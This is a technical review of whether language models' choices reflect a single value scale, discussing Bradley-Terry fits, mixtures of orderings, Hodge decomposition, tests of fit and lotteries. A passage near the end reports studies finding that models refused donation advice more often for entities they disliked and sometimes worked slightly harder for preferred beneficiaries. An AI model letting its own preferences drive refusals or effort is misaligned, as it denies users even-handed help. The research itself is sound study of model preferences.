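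Sorting outcomes into a few broad tiers already comes close to GPT-4o's result on held-out accuracy. Category rules fitted to the same training pairs as the scale, and tested on the same held-out pairs, would be a fairer benchmark than guessing. If the scale did clearly better, especially on close pairs, simple category rules could not be the whole explanation.

### Choosing without computing value

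Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about animals and people. Because some neurons fire more for better options, many think the brain computes a value for each option in a "common currency". Hayden and Niv argue that it usually may not do this. They note that you can choose between an orange and a car without knowing what either is worth. You take the orange if you are very thirsty and the car if you need to travel.

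A bee swarm looking for a new home often chooses well without an overall valuation of any site. Potential sites differ in about 20 ways, such as size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and poorly, then signals to the others how good the site seemed. The swarm picks the site that gains supporters fastest. No bee has computed how good a whole site is, but better sites tend to have more supporters, so an observer could easily mistake the number of supporters for a measure of value.

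Hayden and Niv propose that brains may learn what to do directly, without learning what each option is worth. They illustrate this with an algorithm called actor-critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor adjusts how likely it is to take each action based on whether the reward was better or worse than expected. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor may always take the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The weights no longer show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

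This possibility matters for language models because developers train many of them with algorithms of this family, called policy gradient methods. A separate model or a scoring rule gives each answer a single number as its reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Because the reward comes from outside the language model, a common scale could shape the model's choices during training without the model computing that scale when it chooses.

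Sripada (2026) makes this distinction explicit in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* to defend the common currency view. Sripada argues that even an algorithm that learns actions directly compares rewards for food, safety and other goods on one scale while it learns. Value also plays a role when people choose a decision method. People use different shortcuts for different problems, and in the experiments Sripada cites, they seem to learn which one to use from how accurate each has been and how much effort it has taken. Sripada therefore concludes that shortcuts don't remove value from choice, although someone using one doesn't directly compare the options' overall value.

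That last point is an important concession because the shared value scale hypothesis is about what a model computes when it chooses, so a scale that operated only during training would not count. Sripada also accepts that the common currency view would be false in any area where strong evidence showed that choices come from fixed rules or from rankings without magnitudes.

Sripada also argues that a common scale is more efficient. Without one, an agent would have to store how each kind of good trades off against every other kind, and change many of these records whenever one good became more or less useful. This is a good argument against storing a separate answer for every pair of options, but a much weaker one against storing a rule for each pair of categories. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* fall into 30 categories, which form only 435 pairs, and a language model with billions of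 parameters could easily store a rule for each.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, offer a different defense of a common value scale. People can say how much they like a single item on its own, which seems to require a position on a scale and not just a rank. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, also makes people's choices less transitive. Removing neurons from a simulated network that computes values gave the same option different values depending on whether it came first or second, which created cycles in the choices. Cycles can therefore come from a damaged value system as well as from the absence of one.

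Neither supporters nor critics of the idea that choices depend on computed values expect behavior to settle the question. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* supports the idea but acknowledges that behavioral measures are not enough to verify it. A systematic review, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), still lists whether choices always require an overall subjective value as an open question.

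### Checking the misses by category

The hidden circle shows that overall accuracy can hide where a scale fails. The simplest remedy is to report the misses separately for each pair of categories. With 10 categories, there are 55 groups of comparisons, 45 between different categories and 10 within a single category. Noise around a shared scale should produce misses wherever options are close in value, while a hidden circle would produce about 50% accuracy in three of the groups and near-perfect accuracy in the rest.

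A researcher can also test for this formally by adding a term for each pair of categories to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B + δ_ab))),

where a and b are the categories of A and B, and δ_ab = −δ_ba. If all the choices come from one scale, the δ terms are unnecessary. However, the scores θ can absorb some of them. If a model favors every life over every sum of money by an extra 2 units, raising the scores of all lives by 2 has the same effect. For three categories, only the sum around the loop, δ_ab + δ_bc + δ_ca, is testable, and it is large if the categories form a circle. For K categories, there are (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent loops, which is 36 for 10 categories and 406 for 30.

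This analysis needs test pairs from every pair of categories. A random test set of 1,000 pairs would give only about two test pairs for each of the 435 pairs of categories in *Utility Engineering*. Including twenty for each would take 8,700 test pairs, nearly as many as the 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues used to fit the scale.

The category terms can't detect the category-first chooser, because a single ranking reproduces all of its choices. To detect it, the researcher has to check whether distances measured in one kind of comparison carry over to another.

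### Predicting choices across categories

A direct test of whether distances carry over between categories is to fit the scale on comparisons within categories, plus a few links between them, and then predict all the remaining cross-category choices. Suppose a model picks a car over a kayak 95% of the time and $5,000 over $1,000 80% of the time, and the only link is that it splits evenly between the kayak and $1,000. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds are 19 to 1 for the car over the kayak and 4 to 1 for $5,000 over $1,000, so the car should beat $5,000 with odds of 19 to 4, or about 83% of the time.

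A model with a local heuristic could give the same answers to the first three questions and a different one to the last. For example, its rule might be to take money over any possession once the amount reaches about $1,000. It would then choose the money half the time at $1,000, and nearly always take $5,000 over the car.

Hayden and Niv review an experiment with people that found a failure of this kind. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. Any scale of value favors the option that sometimes brings a reward, but people tended to pick the one that sometimes brought a punishment, apparently because it had been the better choice in its own pair.

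The categories must overlap in value, so the researcher should include small benefits to life and very large sums of money. If every life beat every sum, the scale would predict all of those pairs correctly and the category-first chooser would pass again. Overall accuracy is also not enough to detect circular choices. For the chooser with one hidden circle, nine links could join the ten categories into a single chain, each comparing the worst option in one category with the best option in the next. If the three circular categories were next to each other in the chain, the scale would still predict 97.8% of the other 4,491 cross-category pairs. All 100 misses would be between the first and last of those three categories, so the researcher has to break down the results by pair of categories here too.

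Comparisons within a category may also exaggerate distances. A model will probably choose $5,000 over $1,000 nearly 100% of the time because the choice is easy, even if the extra $4,000 has little effect on its choices between money and a car. The test would then greatly overestimate the gap between the two sums, and its prediction for the car would fail even if the model valued everything on one scale.

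A better version of the test measures the gap between $1,000 and $5,000 by comparing each with a third option. Suppose the model splits evenly between $1,000 and a kayak, and picks $5,000 over the kayak 80% of the time. The gap between the sums is then 1.386 in log-odds. If the model also picks a year of free museum visits over $1,000 in 80% of trials, a single value scale would make the visits worth the same as $5,000, so the model should split evenly between them. A rule that put experiences before money would still pick the museum visits over $5,000 about 80% of the time.

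## One ordering against several

Predictions across categories can fail because a model has no common scale, or because it has several and uses different ones in different answers. The Marquis de Condorcet described the voting version of this problem in 1785. An electorate split evenly between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. A language model that picked one of these rankings at random for each answer would show the same cycle over many answers.

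The best single scale predicts 50% for every pair here. A researcher who compared that scale only with random answers would conclude that the model has no preferences, when it has three complete sets of them.

When one ranking dominates, the opposite mistake is more likely. Suppose the model follows the ranking A, B, C in 59% of its answers, C, A, B in 26%, and B, C, A in 15%. The majority choice on every pair matches A, B, C, so a single scale can predict every winner, even though 41% of the answers came from other rankings. Those rankings show up in the choice rates but not in held-out accuracy. The model picks A over B 85% of the time, B over C 74%, and A over C only 59%. These rates violate moderate stochastic transitivity, so no Thurstonian scale with independent noise can produce them, whatever its variances.

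### Can one noisy ordering explain the contradictions?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether such patterns occur in seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared 50 items on each of four tasks. Two tasks asked factual questions, about which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked for judgments about which joke is funnier and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants, and differ in features such as age, profession and whether they are crossing legally. Each question had four wordings, made from two phrasings, each with and without a role such as "professional comedian".

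They first measured how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items by average win rate, and for every three items A, B and C in that order they calculated

max(max(P_AB, P_BC) − P_AC, 0).

The deficit is the average of this quantity over all triples. A triple with rates of 80%, 80% and 70% contributes 0.10, and one with rates of 80%, 80% and 94% contributes 0.

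Some deficit will appear by chance, so they built a null model of a single ordering with noise. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their average win rates and never falls as that difference grows. They fitted the best curve of this kind to the data and simulated the same number of answers for every pair 1,000 times. The simulated deficit was almost never as large as the real one. To rule out wording and position as the cause, they repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the deficit was still larger than the null model predicted.

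The size of the excess varied far more than its statistical significance. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, the typical excess was 0.092, so the choice between the top and bottom items of a triple fell short by about nine percentage points more than chance would explain. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical excess was 0.0002, which was also statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

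The null model also leaves out an important single-scale model, the unequal-variance Thurstonian scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but this one need not, so rejecting the null doesn't reject it. Measuring the deficit against the smaller of P_AB and P_BC instead of the larger would test this scale, because unequal variances can't violate moderate stochastic transitivity.

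Some of the data may already count against unequal variances. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. A single scale can produce such a cycle only through sampling noise. Chawla and colleagues picked this triple as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

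### Fitting several orderings at once

If a model uses several orderings, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models should describe its choices better than a single one. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted,

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk)))],

where π_k is the share of answers that follow ordering k, θ_Ak is the score of A in that ordering, and α_k is the share of coin flips within it. The fit allows up to five orderings and tends to put the weight on as few of them as the data permit.

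The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k), summarizes the weights. It equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally, and about 2.6 for weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. An asterisk in the table marks estimates for which the fitting algorithm did not converge properly.

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
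| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

One ordering was enough, or very nearly enough, in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task. No model showed the pattern of needing only one ordering for facts but several for judgments. Gemma 4 31B came closest to that pattern, but it had a single ordering for whom to sacrifice and about three for jokes.

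The weights of 59%, 26% and 15% are those Chawla and colleagues found for people. The largest group of human answers protected children and pregnant women, and the next largest protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only ordering resembled that of the largest group, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's two main orderings matched neither group's. The human answers came from many people, so several orderings are unsurprising, whereas a language model's answers all come from the same set of parameters.

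Chawla and colleagues then used five-fold cross-validation to check whether the mixture predicts new choices, measuring the squared error of the predicted choice rates on the held-out pairs. This is a better test than held-out accuracy because it scores the rates as well as the winners. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both a plain Bradley-Terry model and one with a coin-flip term. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

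They say the advantage is small because the fits for jokes and populations found close to one ordering, but their own estimates don't support this. Five of the seven models needed more than one ordering for jokes, and OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for populations. So even when a fit estimates several orderings, they may not predict new choices better than one.

The extra orderings also explain the violations of transitivity less well than the paper suggests. OLMo 3 7B had only one ordering on half-lives, yet its excess deficit there was 0.077, the fifth largest of the 27 the paper reports. Across those 27 combinations, the number of orderings and the excess deficit correlate at only about 0.3. The comparison is rough, because Chawla and colleagues measured the deficit separately for each wording and order but estimated the orderings from all the answers together.

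### What else could look like several orderings

The mixture of five orderings has 254 free parameters for 50 items, compared with 49 for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The comparison did not include a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, which would have 98 parameters. This matters because an option whose value varies a lot can look like evidence of several orderings.

Denver is the 19th largest US city, but two of the orderings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, and the ordering with the most weight put it 41st. About 14% of the triples that include Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%. If most other cities keep roughly the same rank in every ordering, one scale with a very uncertain value for Denver would describe the answers almost as well as several orderings do.

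With enough data, we could tell these two accounts apart. If Denver were third in 40% of answers and 41st in the rest, it would beat nearly every city between those ranks about 40% of the time. If its value followed a normal distribution, its win rate would rise steadily as the other city got smaller. Chawla and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Their limitations section mentions the related problem that correlated noise can look the same as several orderings. Suppose a model has one scale, but its values for children and pregnant women rise and fall together from one answer to the next, so that both groups rank near the top in some answers and near the bottom in others. A mixture of two orderings would describe this well. Any scale whose values fluctuate produces different rankings on different occasions, so "several orderings" and "one scale with correlated noise" can describe the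 same behavior.

Choice rates for separate pairs can't distinguish a few stable rankings from values that drift, but answers from the same conversation might. If a model settled on one of Condorcet's three rankings at the start of each conversation and kept to it, its answers about A and B, B and C, and A and C would never form a cycle. If it answered each question independently at the same rates, a third of conversations would contain a cycle. However, the model can read its earlier answers, so it might stay consistent for that reason alone.

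Pooling answers from different prompts can also create extra orderings. A model might rank the jokes one way when told that it is a professional comedian and another way without that role. The pooled answers would then mix two orderings, even though each prompt produces only one. Chawla and colleagues showed that strong transitivity fails even within a single wording and order, but they estimated the number of orderings from answers pooled over all eight combinations. Fitting the mixture separately to each combination would show how many of the orderings come from the prompts.

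Pooled choices can fit a mixture of rankings even when none of the separate sets does. In the study of moral violations by Wasson and colleagues, none of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 sets of choices fitted a mixture, but their average did. If every separate set fits a mixture, the pooled choices must fit one too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture.

A mixture of orderings can't explain every cycle. Under any such mixture, the three choice probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2, by the triangle inequality. Condorcet's example, with 2/3 for each, reaches that limit. If each of three options beat the next in the cycle 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, which no mixture could produce. The same limit applies to the model that Chawla and colleagues fitted, because Bradley-Terry choices and coin flips are themselves mixtures of rankings. Cycles that exceed the limit could come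 from local heuristics that produce no complete ranking.

The highest estimates in the table are the least reliable. The fit cannot find more than five orderings, so estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 mean that it spread the weight almost evenly over all five. Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices and report that it recovers up to four orderings well but five less well, especially when the orderings resemble each other or coin flips are common. An estimate close to the limit could mean five orderings, more than five, or a different process that the mixture can approximate only by using all five.

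The results on factual questions make it harder to interpret extra orderings as competing values. Qwen 2.5 14B had 4.48 orderings for half-lives, which are matters of fact. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular items, and only interpret the moral and humor results as a "parliament of thoughts". But the same method produced both sets of results, so the distinction comes from the subject of the questions. Their evidence is purely behavioral, and they claim no internal mechanism.

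Even if the extra orderings are real, the model could still have a common scale. Each ordering in the mixture is a Bradley-Terry scale covering all 50 items, so the model might value every option on one scale in each answer but change its priorities between answers. Its scale would not be fixed, but it could still be comparing values. A model that switched between the rules "protect the young" and "protect the law-abiding" could produce similar results. The four tasks don't test whether one scale covers different types of options, because each task compares only options of the same type, such as cities with cities or jokes with jokes.

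### Letting the data choose the curve

Another way to strengthen the single-scale model is to drop the assumption of a logistic curve. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, keeps one score per option but estimates the curve that turns score gaps into choice probabilities, requiring only that it never decreases and is symmetric between the two options.

The method starts with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. It sorts the pairs by score gap and compares the observed choice rates, which must not fall as the gap grows. Suppose gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 have rates of 70%, 64% and 85%. The drop from 70% to 64% violates the requirement, so the method replaces both rates with their average, 67%, and keeps the 85%. It then adjusts the scores to fit the new curve, fits the curve again, and repeats. The error on the fitting data never increases, but the method may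 not find the best scores.

This model can fit choices that come from one scale but that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model gets wrong, such as the choices of a language model with a strong position bias, averaged over both orders. In the earlier calculation with the life, the $5,000 and the kayak, the averaged rates were 66% for neighboring options and 84% for the outer pair, where Bradley-Terry predicted 79%. A free curve can pass through both points. It can also fit the category-first chooser that makes a mistake on 5% of its answers, using a curve that jumps from 5% to 95% at a gap of zero.

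Yamasaki found that the method improved predictions and rankings in simulations and on results from English football, American baseball and men's tennis. However, the fitted curve can reach exactly 0 or 1, so a single surprising answer could make the log loss infinite. Squared error, which Chawla and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

Their null model contains a free curve, but they left it out of the five-fold comparison. Some of the mixture's advantage could therefore come from correcting the shape of the logistic curve. If the mixture still outperformed a free curve and unequal variances, the case for several orderings would be much stronger.

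### Separating a scale from a cycle

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, split a set of comparisons into a part that one scale can explain and a part that it can't, and measure the size of each. They illustrate this with a market in which people trade goods directly. If one unit of the first good buys a units of the second, and one unit of the second buys b units of the third, then one unit of the first should buy a × b units of the third. If this holds for all goods, they can all be priced in a single currency. Otherwise, someone could profit by trading in a circle. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is the same condition that a Bradley-Terry scale places on log-odds.

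To apply this to a language model, let X_AB be the log-odds that the model chooses A over B. The method finds the scores s that minimize the sum of (X_AB − (s_A − s_B))² over all pairs. The fitted gaps s_A − s_B are the part due to one scale, and the residuals are the cyclic part. The sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of the squared log-odds, so we can express each part as a percentage of that total.

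Suppose a model's choices of A over B, B over C and A over C each have log-odds of 1, which means it makes each choice 73% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the best score for each option is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by three, the number of options. The scores are then 2/3 for A, 0 for B and −2/3 for C.

| Choice | Log-odds | Part due to one scale | Cyclic part |
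|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 4/3 | −1/3 |
| Sum of squares | 3 | 8/3 | 1/3 |

A single scale accounts for 89% of the squared total, and the remaining 11% is cyclic. The choices themselves contain no cycle and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The cyclic part appears because the gap between A and C is 1, but on a single scale it would be 2, the sum of the other two gaps.

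If every higher-ranked option beats every lower-ranked one with the same log-odds, the cyclic share grows with the number of options. One scale then accounts for 2(n + 1)/(3n) of the squared total for n options. That is 75% for the eight options of the category-first chooser with a constant error rate, and about 67% for 500 options. So about a third of the total can be cyclic even when the choices follow one ranking perfectly. A large cyclic part means that the distances don't add up in log-odds, which could be due to contradictory choices or the wrong curve. Condorcet's cycle is 100% cyclic, and the earlier example with rates of 80%, 80% and 70% is 27% cyclic.

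When researchers have compared only some of the pairs, Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic part into inconsistencies within triangles and those that appear only in longer loops. They suggest that if the inconsistency is mostly within triangles, the coarse ranking is probably sound but the order of close items is not. In their example, food critics might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. Inconsistency around longer loops would be a bigger problem for a shared value scale because it could involve options that are far apart, and a check of triangles alone would miss it.

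### Formal tests of fit

Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability", but noise inflates it. If the answers to 50 options were pure noise, the 49 free scores would fit only 4% of the sum of squares on average, and the other 96% would look cyclic. Researchers therefore need to know how large the leftover part would be if one scale and sampling noise had produced the answers.

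Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, work this out for comparisons with numerical results, such as the margin of victory in a game. They multiply each pair's squared leftover by the number of times that pair was compared, then add up the products. They then derive the distribution of this sum when a single scale is correct, which gives a threshold for rejecting the scale. They also discuss an extension to yes-or-no choices.

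The new test can detect contradictions that cycle counts miss. In one simulation, preferences among 30 options mostly followed a scale, but a cyclic part was added to two triangles (sets of three options) that shared a pair. With 10 comparisons per pair, the classic test of counting cycles detected the problem 7.8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. A test based on the size of the inconsistency in each triangle detected it 50% of the time, and the new test detected it 82% of the time. Counting cycles discards the sizes of the preferences, which contain most of the evidence.

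Power still depends on which options the researcher tests. Singh and Davidov show that a few inconsistent triangles become undetectable as the number of options grows. If a researcher can name the suspect options in advance, a test restricted to them can succeed where a test of the whole set fails. For example, if a chooser's preferences run in a circle among human jobs, wildlife and AI rights, the researcher would test the options from those three categories on their own.

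*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) presents a test of whether forced choices fit a given model. The test covers any model in which the probability of choosing one option over another is a fixed function of the difference between their scores, including Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model. It fits the scores to half of the answers and uses the other half to estimate how far the true choice probabilities are from the fitted ones. The data are split so that the scores aren't tested against the same noise they were fitted to.

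The estimate also corrects for a bias that would otherwise make the distance too large. If the true rate is 50% and there are 10 answers, the square of the observed rate averages 0.275 instead of 0.25. To set the threshold, Makur and Singh simulate many datasets from models that satisfy the hypothesis and take the 95th percentile of the results. When the researcher has compared every pair, the smallest average distance the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of options and k is the number of answers per pair. Detecting a deviation half as large therefore takes four times as many answers per pair.

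They applied the test to votes in which people compared two chatbots' responses. They started with the chatbots that appeared most often and added more, repeating the test on many random splits of the data. With about nine chatbots, both models fitted well, and about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 chatbots, about 60% did. A scale that fits a few options can therefore fail on a larger set, partly because more options mean more comparisons that could contradict it.

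Using this test on a language model's choices would require two changes. First, it would need a position term. Makur and Singh treat "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, but their models assume that order makes no difference, so position bias alone could lead the test to reject a good scale. Second, the test assumes the same noise for every option, as does the null model of Chawla and colleagues. To test the scale in *Utility Engineering*, a researcher would have to fit the means and variances to half of the answers, simulate new answers from that fit, and check whether the other half deviates from it more than the simulated answers do.

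## Predicting lotteries, free answers and effort from the fitted scale

A scale can pass a formal test of fit and still describe only how a model answers one kind of question. The fits so far have used some forced choices to predict others. If the model relies on rules that apply only when a question offers options A and B, its fitted scores should predict nothing in other formats. If it uses one scale whenever it evaluates something, the scores should also predict how it values gambles, what it names when no options are listed, and perhaps how hard it works for a reward. The less the new task resembles forced choice, the fewer narrow rules could explain a correct prediction.

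### Using gambles to check distances

Choices involving gambles depend on how far apart outcomes are in value as well as on their order. If a kayak has a utility of 0, $5,000 a utility of 1 and $500,000 a utility of 1.5, a coin flip between the kayak and the $500,000 has an average utility of 0.75, so a sure $5,000 is better. Raising the utility of $500,000 to 3 keeps the order but increases the average to 1.5, so the flip becomes the better choice.

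Decision theorists call such a gamble a lottery. A scale has the expected utility property if the utility of every lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p_i × U(o_i).

Pairwise choices mainly test the order of the options, and the distances between options in a Thurstonian fit depend on its assumption about noise. Lotteries provide another way to measure those distances. If the two sets of distances agree, they are probably not an artifact of that assumption.

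Lotteries can also identify the category-first chooser, which always puts lives before money. Suppose it also prefers any chance of saving a life to any sum. It would then take a 1% chance of saving 10 lives, with $10 otherwise, over a sure $10,000. The ranks from 1 to 8 that reproduced its other choices give this lottery an average of 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.05, far below the 4 for $10,000, so they predict the wrong choice. A researcher could fit this choice by placing the lives much further above the money, but the new scale would still fail for a small enough chance of saving a life.

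Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, among the options in their forced choices. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The mean absolute difference had a correlation of −0.874 with MMLU scores, so the two values tended to be closer in more capable models.

How close they came is harder to judge. The plot's axis runs from 1.0 down to 0.3, while five example outcomes elsewhere in the paper have utilities between −0.76 and 0.92. If both use the same units, a difference of 0.3 is nearly a fifth of the range between the worst and best examples. The paper also gives no baseline from a simpler rule, though a model that ignored the odds and placed every lottery halfway between its two outcomes would get a perfect score on 50/50 lotteries. As with held-out accuracy, part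 of the trend could come from small models answering more erratically.

### Arithmetic and implied odds

Larger models might also do better because they are better at arithmetic. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out a calculation, but a capable model can do simple sums internally.

Averaging the dollar amounts would not be enough to satisfy the expected utility property, which requires the model to average utilities. Averaging dollars would value a coin flip between $100 and $10,000 at $5,050. But if a model's utility grows with the logarithm of the amount, as Mazeika and colleagues found for many goods, the flip should have the same utility as $1,000, which is ten times the smaller prize and a tenth of the larger one. A more plausible objection is that the model averages utilities only because the question states the odds, and does not normally evaluate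 uncertain events that way.

To address this, they also used implied lotteries, which describe an uncertain event without giving any probabilities. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is in effect a lottery over the possible Democratic winners. Its utility was roughly the average of the candidates' utilities, and the difference between the two again shrank with capability (correlation −0.676). MMLU scores account for about 76% of the variation in this difference across models for stated lotteries and about 46% for implied ones. So larger models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on reading percentages, but the trend is weaker without them.

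The election example is also an easy one. A model that ranked politicians mostly by party would give all the Democratic candidates similar utilities, so the result would hold whatever probabilities the model assigned, because any weighted average of similar numbers is close to all of them. An implied lottery whose possible outcomes differ widely in value would be a stronger test, but its average depends heavily on the probabilities, so the researcher needs to know what probabilities the model assigns. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), ask the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fit the costs that best explain the decisions given those probabilities.

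Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* checks whether models value things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burned out. Working hard leads to the promotion 70% of the time, and not working for it 20% of the time. If the model values only the endings, working hard is worth 0.7 × P + 0.3 × B, where P and B are the utilities of the promotion and the burnout, and not working for it is worth 0.2 × P + 0.8 × B. The utility gap between the two starting points should be half the gap between the two endings.

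More capable models' utilities fitted such formulas better, with a correlation of −0.556 between the size of the mismatch and MMLU scores. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, the trend disappeared (the correlation was 0.134). They describe the mismatches with unrealistic probabilities as much larger, but the axes of the two plots cover similar ranges, so the difference is probably mostly among the stronger models. This control shows that the formulas don't fit with just any probabilities, but it doesn't show that a model works out the value of hard work from the value of a promotion, since it learned from text in which people praise both.

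All of these examples also stay within one type of outcome, such as money, politicians or one person's career. Portfolio studies such as Buchanan and Foster's have the same limit, because they only compare money with money. Lotteries that mix lives with money or possessions would test the shared value scale more directly.

### Answers without a list of options

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire. Separately, they measured the model's utilities for saving each painting, and counted how often its answer had the highest utility. This share rose with capability (its correlation with MMLU scores was 0.873) and was just over 60% for the largest models.

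Picking at random from k options would select the top one 1/k of the time, but the paper doesn't say how many options each question had. Even a chooser with a perfect value scale would sometimes name its second or third favorite because of noise. The table shows how often a chooser that follows Luce's choice axiom would name its top option if each option beat the next in the ranking at the same rate.

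| Options | Random choice | Each beats the next 62% of the time | 73% of the time | 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 51% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 43% | 64% | 86% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 63% | 86% |

A score of 60% is well above chance unless the questions had only two options. It is also about what one scale would produce if the best option usually beat the next one about 73% of the time, so the other 40% of answers may still be consistent with the scale. But if the models' preferences were much stronger, 60% would be lower than expected from one scale, and something other than the fitted utilities would have to explain many of the answers. For example, a model might name the first painting it recalls, or fail to recall the one it ranks highest.

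The free answers are good evidence that the model isn't using rules that apply only to questions with an A and a B, but weaker evidence that the scale measures value. A model that named the museum's most famous painting and picked the more famous painting from each pair would score very well. This is a realistic possibility, since measures of a film's reputation predicted much of its score in Jee and Shaw's film study. The museum question also compares paintings only with other paintings.

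Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and the share of its free answers that named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. They interpret this as the model still mostly using its utilities. But the result doesn't show that the utilities cause the answers. If the training hardly changed the utilities of the options in the free questions, the answers would match them about as often as before whether or not the utilities caused them. A better test would change the utilities of those options and check whether the free answers changed too.

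### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences also predict the work models do for users, which takes more effort than naming a painting. They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, and derived a ranking from the choices. The models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

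When a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to, the advice closely matched the models' own preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Both questions are close to the original one, so these results are unsurprising. Refusals are less similar to the original question, but all five models refused more often to give donation advice when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The preferences may influence refusals, or whatever makes an entity controversial may both lower its rank and make the model cautious.

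The models' preferences hardly affected their test scores. Five models answered reading comprehension questions for a user who would donate any prize money to a particular entity. Two were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, and one of these answered about 64 more questions correctly, out of 9,427, for its most preferred entity than for its least preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and the other two showed no significant relationship. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, including hacking challenges, but they tested only ten entities and caution that they could have missed a small effect.

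### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Reading questions have right answers, so a model that already does its best has little room to improve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman looked for tasks with more room. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted a Thurstonian scale to each model's choices in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and US policies. The 28 scales predicted between 88.9% and 100% of held-out choices, averaging 94.4%. In the three domains about saving lives, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved.

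The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome, with one from the top third of the model's own ranking for that domain and the other from the bottom third. For example, one version might offer to save 1,000 people of some religion and the other to save one person.

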